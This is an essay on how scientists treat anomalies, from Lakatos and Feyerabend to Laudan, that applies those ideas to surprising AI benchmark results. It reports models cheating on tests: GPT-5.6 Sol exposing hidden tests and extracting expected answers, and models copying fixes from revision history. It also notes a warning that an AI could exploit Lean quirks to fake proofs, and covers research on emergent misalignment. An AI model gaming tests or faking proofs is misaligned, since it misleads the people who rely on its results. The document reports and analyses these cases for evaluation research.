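Lakatos wanted a rule that allowed for the stubbornness Kuhn described and still gave scientists reasons to abandon a theory. He proposed that scientists judge a *research programme*, a series of theories that share a *hard core* of central claims, instead of a single theory. In the Newtonian programme, the core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravity. A *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core. When a prediction fails, scientists in the programme agree to change something in the belt.

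A programme also includes a plan for improving its models, which Lakatos called its *positive heuristic*. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed Sun. This conflicted with his third law, so he had the planet and the Sun both move round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with solid balls, and finally allowed the planets to pull on one another. He made most of these changes to fix problems in the theory, not because its predictions had failed. Newton knew that his early models were false, so he would have learned little from an observation that contradicted one of them. Einstein likewise kept his draft theory when it accounted for only 18 arcseconds of the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit.

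Scientists can always protect a programme's core, so its merit depends on how they do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* sets out two conditions for a programme to be *progressive*. Each new version must predict something unexpected that the previous version did not, and some of these predictions must come true. If the changes only accommodate results after they are found, the programme is *degenerating*.

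Lakatos's *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* gives an example of testable and untestable ways to rescue a theory from a conflicting result. A thread that should break under a weight of one pound is holding an iron weight of two pounds. Someone might suggest that a magnet in the ceiling is pulling the iron up, which can be tested by replacing the iron with brass, or that moisture has made the thread stronger, which can be tested with a dry thread. Someone else might call the thread a "superthread" and declare that superthreads never break, but this removes the contradiction only by changing a word and makes no predictions.

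Lakatos also counted two less obvious kinds of change as ad hoc. The first kind makes new predictions, but no one has confirmed any of them. He included here Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald's proposal that objects shrink slightly along their direction of motion, which explained why physicists could not detect the Earth's motion through the ether. The second kind may make successful predictions, but scientists have patched it onto the programme instead of developing it from the programme's own plan.

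By these standards, Newton's programme was doing very well after the discovery of Neptune, but its later work on Mercury did not go well. The Vulcan hypothesis gave new predictions that failed, and Seeliger's dust hypothesis gave hardly any. A follower of Lakatos in 1900 could have said that this part of the programme was degenerating. But Lakatos held that "there must be no elimination without the acceptance of a better theory", and no rival was doing better, so his follower would have had no reason to give up the programme.

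This describes what astronomers did and gives a reason for it, but Lakatos admitted that the reason has a limit. With enough ingenuity and some luck, he wrote, people can defend any theory progressively for a long time, even a false one. So a progressive programme is a good one to work on, but its success does not by itself show that its core is true. He thought that connecting progress with truth would need a further principle about learning from experience, which his rules did not supply.

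### How long to wait

About a century passed between Prout's paper and Aston's measurements. The followers of Copernicus waited even longer to see one of their predictions confirmed. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against more distant ones over the year. Astronomers looked for this shift, called stellar parallax, and did not find it. Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away for the shift to show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody detected it until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published and long after astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves.

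Cases like these are the basis of Feyerabend's objection to Lakatos. A programme that has been degenerating for decades may be about to recover, and Feyerabend asks, in Lakatos and Musgrave's collection, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" He argues that without a time limit, nobody knows when to apply Lakatos's standards, and they become a "verbal ornament". But any limit would be arbitrary, and would open the standards to much the same criticism that Lakatos had made of Popper's, that they reject theories too soon.

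Lakatos accepted that scientists are never obliged to give up a research programme. They may rationally stay with one after a rival has overtaken it, because it could still recover. But he required honesty about the record, and wrote that the scores of the rival sides must be "recorded and publicly displayed at all times". He compared staying with a losing programme to playing a risky game, which is reasonable as long as the players do not deceive themselves about the risk. He also thought that the record should affect support, so journals could refuse papers that only restate or patch a degenerating programme, and research foundations could refuse to fund it.

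Feyerabend was right that this gives no rule for when to stop. The reply also moves part of the problem to editors and funders, who still have to decide how long a programme must do badly before they act. But a score can be useful without a deadline, because funders can give a struggling programme less money rather than none. It also matters whether anyone else is likely to find the answer. A foundation that stopped funding work on Prout's hypothesis in 1890 would probably have done little harm, because isotopes were discovered through research on radioactivity, which physicists and chemists pursued for other reasons.

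A public score would also have been informative in Prout's case. In 1890 it would have recorded a striking pattern among the lighter elements, no good explanation for chlorine, and several failed attempts to find one. A young chemist could have seen that the project was risky and decided whether to work on it.

### Failures to explain

The anomalies discussed so far are results that contradict a prediction. The American philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that a theory can also have *non-refuting anomalies*, which are facts the theory ought to explain but implies nothing about.

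One of his examples is that all the planets go round the Sun in the same direction and in nearly the same plane. Newton's laws allow this, but they would also allow some planets to go the other way. If each of the seven planets known in 1796 had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven going the same way would have been 1 in 64. Descartes's older theory explained the shared direction by having a single whirlpool of matter carry all the planets round. In 1796 Laplace proposed that the Sun and planets had formed from one rotating cloud, which would explain the shared direction within Newton's theory.

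Laudan also held that an unsolved problem becomes an anomaly for a theory only once another theory has solved it. This fits the case of Mercury, whose 43 arcseconds counted much more heavily against Newton's theory after November 1915. But the philosopher Alan Musgrave objected that Mercury's orbit was a problem for the theory long before that, and the years Le Verrier and Newcomb spent on it support him. A rival's solution is better described as adding weight to an anomaly than as creating it.

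Caamaño-Alegre, in *Making Sense of Non-Refuting Anomalies*, agrees with Musgrave but sees a further difficulty. No theory explains everything, so someone has to decide which unexplained facts count against it. If scientists decide this themselves, they can protect a theory by declaring every awkward fact outside its domain. She proposes that a fact belongs to a theory's domain if it closely resembles the theory's standard applications, or if any likely cause of it would involve them. The fact that the planets all orbit the sun in the same direction passes both tests. Newton's theory already dealt with the paths of comets and planets, and any plausible explanation of the shared direction would involve forces and moving bodies. Brownian motion was harder to place, because biologists, chemists and physicists all tried to explain it during the nineteenth century, and it was unclear which field's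 theory should account for it.

Her test is useful against arbitrary exclusions, but it admits too many facts. Kepler tried to explain the relative sizes of the planets' orbits with a set of nested geometrical solids. Astronomers now think that the sizes follow no such law and depend on how the solar system happened to form. Caamaño-Alegre says that accidental facts of this kind usually lack a close connection with a theory's standard applications. But an orbit's size depends on forces and moving bodies as much as its direction does. The difference is that the planets' shared direction is a striking regularity and the sizes of their orbits are not, and people can disagree about what is striking.

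A failure to explain is also weaker evidence against a theory than a contradiction. Laplace explained why the planets orbit in the same direction by proposing that they formed from a rotating cloud. He didn't have to change Newton's laws, so the shared direction had never been a reason to think them false. A failure to explain a fact becomes more serious when a rival theory's central claims explain it. For example, geologists who believed the continents had always stayed in place could not explain why the coasts of Africa and South America fit together so well. Alfred Wegener could, because he thought the continents had once been joined.

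People had noticed for centuries that the coastlines of Africa and South America fit together on maps, but few saw this as a problem for geology. The physicist Alan Lightman and the historian Owen Gingerich collected cases like this in *When Do Anomalies Begin?* (1992). They argued that scientists recognise some facts as anomalies only after a new theory has explained them, and until then ignore them or take them as given. Another example is that an object's resistance to being pushed is exactly proportional to its weight. Newton checked this with pendulums, but it remained an unexplained coincidence in his theory until Einstein made it a foundation of general relativity.

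A more recent case concerns the density of the universe. One second after the Big Bang, it must have matched a critical value to within about one part in 10¹⁵, or the universe would look quite different today. Robert Dicke pointed this out in 1969, but most cosmologists treated it as a serious problem only after 1981, when Alan Guth proposed that a brief period of very fast expansion had driven the density to that value.

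Lightman and Gingerich's examples of anomalies are mostly facts that the old theory permitted but did not explain. Scientists may see nothing odd about such a fact until somebody shows that it could have a reason, so a scientist who tries to judge a theory by listing its known anomalies will probably leave some out. Lightman and Gingerich did not claim that all anomalies go unnoticed in this way. A contradiction is easy to notice because the calculated value differs from the observed one, as it did for Mercury's orbit.

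### Can a theory be refuted without a rival?

Kuhn and Lakatos both argued that conflicting results alone are not enough reason to give up a theory, at least a large one. Their main argument is that every such theory always conflicts with some observations. Kuhn wrote that if every failure to fit were a reason for rejection, scientists would have to reject all theories at all times. Something else must therefore explain why they give up some theories and keep others, and the obvious candidate is that a better theory has become available.

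Lakatos adds that experiments often become "crucial" only in retrospect. In 1802 Thomas Young claimed that the pattern made by light from two slits settled whether light consists of waves or particles. Physicists accepted this only much later, after Fresnel had developed the wave theory and supporters of the particle theory could not match its progress.

Feyerabend went further, arguing that scientists may be unable even to find the evidence against a theory without a rival theory. Nineteenth-century physicists held that no process can keep turning the heat of its surroundings into motion while everything stays at one temperature. Brownian motion conflicts with this, because the heat of the liquid keeps the particles moving. But nobody could have shown this by watching the particles and measuring the heat, since the amounts are far too small. Physicists needed the rival theory, that heat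 is the motion of molecules, to know what to measure. Einstein used it in 1905 to calculate that a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across should drift about six thousandths of a millimetre in a minute. Jean Perrin's experiments a few years later confirmed his formula.

There are also good reasons to think that a theory can be refuted without a rival, just as a detective can clear a suspect without knowing who committed the crime. Astronomers had given up Vulcan by 1908, although they had no accepted explanation of Mercury's orbit. Physicists later gave up a much more basic principle in the same way. Until 1956 they assumed that a process and its mirror image obey the same laws. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang then noticed that nobody had checked this for the force behind radioactive beta decay. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues lined up cobalt nuclei in a magnetic field, at a temperature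 close to absolute zero, and found that more electrons came out in one direction than in the other. Early in 1957 physicists accepted that mirror symmetry fails for this force, about a year before they had a satisfactory theory of it.

Kuhn regarded that experiment as the product of an earlier crisis in particle physics, and Lee and Yang had at least suggested that the symmetry might fail. But their suggestion was hardly a theory. If merely saying that a principle is false counts as offering a rival to it, then every principle has a rival, and the claim that refutation requires one is empty.

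The dispute is partly over words. Lakatos calls any accepted conflict with observation a refutation, and keeps "rejection" and "elimination" for the decision to drop a theory. In his terms, Mercury's orbit refuted Newton's law in the nineteenth century, and astronomers rejected the law after 1915. He and Popper can therefore agree that an observation may show a theory to be false even when there is no alternative theory. But Lakatos denies that scientists should then stop using the theory. He is surely right, since an astronomer who gave up Newton's law in 1900 would have had no way to predict an eclipse.

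A rival theory matters more when more assumptions could be at fault. Mirror symmetry made a simple prediction, that equal numbers of electrons would come out in both directions, and Wu's group could check their equipment by reversing the magnetic field. Astronomers studying Mercury's orbit could not rule out every possible arrangement of unseen matter one at a time, so they needed a rival theory as a reason to stop looking.

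Feyerabend argued that if rival theories help scientists find and interpret the evidence against a theory, scientists should develop rivals all the time instead of waiting for the crisis that Kuhn described. He pointed out that nineteenth-century physicists had done so. They worked with three theories that did not fit together (mechanics, a separate theory of heat, and Maxwell's electromagnetism), and the conflicts between them led to relativity and quantum theory. Kuhn answered that detailed work within one theory shows scientists where to test it. Le Verrier found the discrepancy of 38 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit because he trusted Newton's law enough to spend years on the calculations. But both kinds of work can go on at once. Feyerabend thought most physicists could continue with their puzzles as long as a few were developing alternatives.

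## Checking a surprising result from an AI system

Researchers usually use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks that a program grades automatically, to measure what an AI model can do. No theory predicts the score as exactly as Newton's law predicts an orbit, so a score is surprising when it is far from what earlier models or similar tests led people to expect. A surprising score may reveal something new about the model or a fault in the test. Duhem's argument applies too, because a score measures ability only if several auxiliary hypotheses are true.

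### What a test score assumes

Many of these assumptions concern the model's training or how testers run the test. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Elicitation* means the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to get a model to show what it can do. The *harness* is the software that presents the test to the model, manages its tools and memory, and collects its answers.

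| Assumption | If it is false, the score is | A separate check |
|---|---|---|
| The questions and the grader are correct | Usually too low, but too high if the grader is lax | Experts solve the tasks themselves and review what the grader accepted and rejected |
| The answers were not in the training data | Too high | Use new questions, or see whether the model can complete the old ones from a fragment |
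| Elicitation was adequate | Too low | Test again with better prompts, more time or other tools |
| The harness is neutral | Too high or too low | Run the same model in another harness, changing one setting at a time |
| The model did the task instead of gaming the score | Usually too high | Read the record of its work, close the loophole and repeat the test |

People who doubt AI models can blame contamination for any surprising success, and people who expect a lot from them can blame poor elicitation for any surprising failure. Both explanations are often right, but either can become ad hoc unless people test what it predicts. If a model passed by remembering answers, its score should drop on new questions of the same difficulty. If poor elicitation lowered its score, the score should rise when testers improve the elicitation. This second prediction is harder to refute, because testers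 can try only a few of the possible prompts and someone can always suggest another. So a person who blames elicitation should say which change would help.

### A collapse on hard puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, compared reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning, with similar ordinary models that do not (DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, for example). The researchers tested them on four kinds of puzzle, making each harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people crossing a river. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. The researchers concluded that reasoning models reach the same fundamental limits as ordinary models, only on larger puzzles.

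*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributed the result to the test, objecting among other things that it did not separate a model's ability to reason from the amount of text the model can produce. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. Suppose a model can write at most 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and needs about 10 for each move. It can then write out the solution for 12 disks but not for 13, even if it can work out every move correctly.

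The other objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot get across if the boat holds only three people. A grader that checks for a working list of moves gives zero to every answer to such a puzzle, including a correct statement that it is impossible.

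These faults make the zeros on the largest puzzles of these two kinds nearly worthless as evidence about reasoning, but they don't account for the whole result. In the checkers puzzle, the player swaps two rows of n checkers, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The puzzle always has a solution, and ten checkers on each side need only 120 moves, yet the Apple researchers reported a collapse there too.

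The reply recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a short program that would print the moves. This would separate knowing a method from applying it thousands of times without a mistake. But programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, so a model could recall one without working anything out, which would contaminate a check on elicitation. Unfamiliar puzzles with short, verified solutions would be a better test. The reply is right that Apple's results don't establish a fundamental limit, but it doesn't show that the models could have solved the puzzles they failed. Its acknowledgements credit Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing, and thank readers who found a mistake in an earlier draft.

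### Random rewards that raised test scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported a surprising success with a common method of training models in mathematics. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and the training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on this method, correct rewards raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards, given regardless of whether an answer was right, raised it by 21.4 points, about three quarters as much.

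A model can't learn which answers are correct from rewards that don't depend on correctness, so Qwen's improvement must have had another cause. To narrow it down, researchers changed the model and the test. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's release.

Another group then tested for contamination directly. They gave each model the first 60% of every MATH-500 problem and checked whether it could produce the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B reconstructed only 3.8%. On a benchmark that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

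Contamination is therefore a good reason to distrust MATH-500 scores for this model, but it does not fully explain the improvement. Qwen had seen the problems before the experiment began, so its memory of them could have raised the starting score too. Something in the training must have brought the answers out. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Shao's group argued instead that clipping, a rule that limits how far each training step can change the model, strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen included reasoning in computer code. A third group thinks this effect is too small to explain the improvement, and reports gains in strong models outside the Qwen family.

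Part of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the prompt format can greatly affect the scores of Qwen's mathematics models before any training. If the first prompt suited the model badly, training could raise the score just by getting the model used to the format. Poor elicitation before training and contamination of the test could then both have contributed to the surprising result.

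Experiments on other models also weaken the case that the effect is peculiar to Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers used random rewards to train a version of OLMo-2 on "problems" that were strings of random tokens. The outcome depended heavily on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. They suggest that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

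### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability as a *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

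The estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts.

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Successes | More than 270 | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The estimates vary this much partly because the test has so few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks should take a person 16 hours or more. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

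The best way to count cheating depends on what someone wants to know. A user who wants working software gets nothing from a program that only fools the tests, so it makes sense to count cheating as failure. But someone worried about what the model could do if it tried may find the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours too low, since the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts would be reasonable if the model had cheated on tasks at random, but it leaves the longest tasks underrepresented.

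METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That is a sensible use of prior knowledge, but it would also lead METR to doubt a real, sudden jump in ability. A better check would be to close the loopholes, state clearly which methods are forbidden and run the long tasks again. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so a second run might give quite different results.

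### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a person. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which surprised OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two OpenAI researchers, traces much of the failure to the harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The researchers changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it, a method they call compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and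 the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its researchers identified a specific fault and showed that removing it made a difference.

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

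| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When OpenAI announced the 99.9%, many people compared it with the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that it had made the same comparison and points out that the older model had taken the test in the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% under the same conditions. That score is about eight times as high as the older model's, and a change of harness can't explain the difference. At maximum effort, changing the harness added 36 points.

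ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness tests models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the other harness tests a model with the memory features its maker designed for it. The Standard harness puts models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning at a disadvantage, but a harness built around one company's features makes comparisons with other companies' models harder. ARC Prize's staff also can't see the private reasoning, so they can't inspect everything that contributed to the higher score.

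The table also contains a small anomaly. In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort, although more reasoning otherwise helped. Someone could start by repeating those two runs to see whether the difference is just chance.

### How often the test itself is wrong

Two audits by OpenAI give some idea of how often the questions or the grader are at fault. Both cover programming benchmarks in which a model receives a description of a problem in real software and has to change the code to fix it. The change passes if it satisfies hidden tests.

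The first benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks. OpenAI chose them in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each of which three experts had reviewed so that faulty ones could be removed. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

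Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved every other task would score 83.6%, so a best score of 80.9% left little room for honest improvement. The slowdown may have been due more to the test than to the models.

The faulty tasks helped detect contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. One required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had retained information about the parameter from a later version of the software. These tasks worked like a laboratory control, since a model that had not been trained on the answers should have failed them. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies for contamination, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task for at least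 some problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 tended to fail. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, where lax tests might have passed bad solutions, so it could only make the models look better. The biologists Dunbar studied also examined unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones, with the same effect.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A few months later, it audited that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. The audit also looked for tests that were too easy to pass, which was the fault the engineers named most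 often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures, which also count tasks whose tests are too easy, a flaw that does not make a task unsolvable. The engineers' total falls to about 25% when that flaw is excluded.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the software's revision history. According to the software company Hyrax (2026), researchers at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, blocked access to that history and restricted internet access. Claude Opus 4.8's score then fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If Hyrax's account is right, this is a good example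 of a separate check, because the researchers removed the suspected cause and measured the score again.

With error rates like these, it makes sense to suspect the test first. But if 16% of the tasks wrongly reject correct solutions, they can lower a score by at most 16 percentage points. If a system scores 20% on such a benchmark, most of its failures must have another cause.

### Checking proofs that AI systems produce

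Mathematical proofs seem easier to check, because a proof is either valid or not, regardless of how its author found it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the manuscripts form 372 families of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

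Many of the manuscripts came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If a sign error breaks an argument, Lean won't accept it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without a Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would help outsiders judge the unchecked proofs, because they can't currently tell how often the model writes a convincing but wrong proof.

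If Lean accepts a complete proof that adds no axioms, the formal statement being proved almost certainly follows from the usual axioms of mathematics. People still have to check whether that statement says what the paper claims. Rute (2025) warned on a forum for Lean users that an AI system might exploit quirks of Lean to make a proof look sound. One simple way is to give the theorem contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows. A tool called Comparator is meant to catch such tricks, but Rute did not know whether it was ready for use.

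A correct Lean proof can also accompany an incorrect written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They claimed that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true, but supported it with the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this factorisation gives −1, while the original polynomial gives 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the argument into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the written argument was sound.

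Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One step in the written paper requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean step requires five, so it proves something weaker. Another step reaches a different bound by a different argument. The three mathematicians say the Lean version does not verify the written proof, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

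The mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but much more to mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the written paper, because Lean may never have checked that step. They also need to follow the argument. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

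Lean can't check whether a result is new, either. *AI and Math State of the Art*, an anonymous briefing, reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found ten existing papers that solved them. Checking the proofs again would not have revealed this, but a literature search did.

All of these checks require access to the proof. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that physicists use to describe fundamental forces. Hindustan Times reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI gave it to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. Until they release it, mathematicians outside the committee can't check it for errors.

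## What a confirmed surprise in AI counts against

Once researchers have confirmed a surprising result from an AI system, they still have to say which claim it contradicts. Le Verrier could say this about Mercury because he had derived the planet's motion from Newton's law, and the unexplained 38 arcseconds were the difference between the predicted and observed motion. Many surprises in AI conflict only with what people in the field vaguely expected. If nobody wrote the expectation down, one person can later claim that the result overturns a theory, while another claims that nobody ever believed the theory.

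*Scaling laws* are the main exception. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes them as suggesting a correlation between the computing used to train a model and what the model can do. A common form is L = A × C^(−b), where L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and C is the amount of computing. Researchers estimate A and b from smaller models. Suppose b is 0.05 and a small model has a loss of 3.0. A model trained with 100 times as much computing should have a loss of 3.0 × 100^(−0.05), or about 2.38. If its loss is 2.60, the prediction has failed, although the cause could be poor data, bad training settings or a bug.

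Such a law is more like Hall's exponent for gravity than Einstein's equations, because people chose its numbers to fit past results. When it fails, it may only need new numbers. For example, AISI reports that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete has been doubling every few months, and that recent models exceeded its earlier trends. This counted against the old doubling rate, but hardly against any explanation of why models improve. A scaling law for loss doesn't predict whether a model will give harmful advice.

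Researchers disagree about whether the field has any theories firm enough to refute. Sceptics say that engineers can build a more capable model without being able to predict or explain how it works, much as healers once used remedies without knowing why they worked. On this view, a surprise can show that a method is unreliable, but there is no theory for it to count against. Others reply that chemistry was a science long before anyone could derive chemical reactions from physics. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises research on emergent misalignment, a well-known surprise, for reporting new behaviours found by chance or explaining them as if models were people, and calls for a general account of how models generalise from their training data. The field does seem to lack an equivalent of Newton's laws, but a surprise can still refute a modest hypothesis about training if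 someone has stated what the hypothesis rules out.

### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

Developers often *fine-tune* a language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, as one would expect, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Betley's group called this effect *emergent misalignment*. A model is misaligned if it does not reliably act as its developers intend.

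The group also ran two controls. In one, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. In the other, they presented the insecure code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the text was nearly identical but the implied intent was different, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough either, and the effect also depended on whether the assistant seemed to be giving bad code to someone who had not asked for it.

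The result counts against the hypothesis that training a model on a narrow task produces only narrow changes in its behavior. Few people had defended this as a theory, but anyone who fine-tuned a model for one task and then tested it only on that task was relying on it. According to one later study, broad misalignment is easier to produce than narrow misalignment, which would make the hypothesis nearly the opposite of the truth.

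Other researchers soon found the effect under different conditions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with other training data, with reinforcement learning (training by reward), and in models that had never had safety training. Those models had no safety training to lose, so its erosion, the cause proposed in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, can't fully explain the effect. Studies listed in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) report the effect from examples placed in a prompt, without fine-tuning, and from training in which a model learned to exploit flaws in how its work was graded.

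Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared the internal activity of models before and after fine-tuning. They found patterns they call "misaligned persona" features, and one of these, a toxic persona, controlled the effect most strongly. In their account, a model learns from its original training text how various kinds of characters speak, and fine-tuning on insecure code makes it answer more like the bad ones. They also reversed the effect by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples.

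A correlation between a pattern and bad behaviour would be weak evidence that the pattern causes the behaviour, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports what happened when researchers removed or added the pattern.

| What the researchers did | Rate of broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned the model as usual | 27.7% |
| Removed the persona pattern from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
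| Removed the same pattern from the updates to the model's weights | 26.6% |
| Added the pattern to a model that they had not fine-tuned | Up to 45.4% |

The third row helps test a rival explanation, that broad misalignment is a by-product of training because the updates that teach the narrow task also happen to change unrelated behaviour. If these updates caused the misalignment by changing the model along the persona pattern, blocking that part of them should have reduced it, but it made almost no difference.

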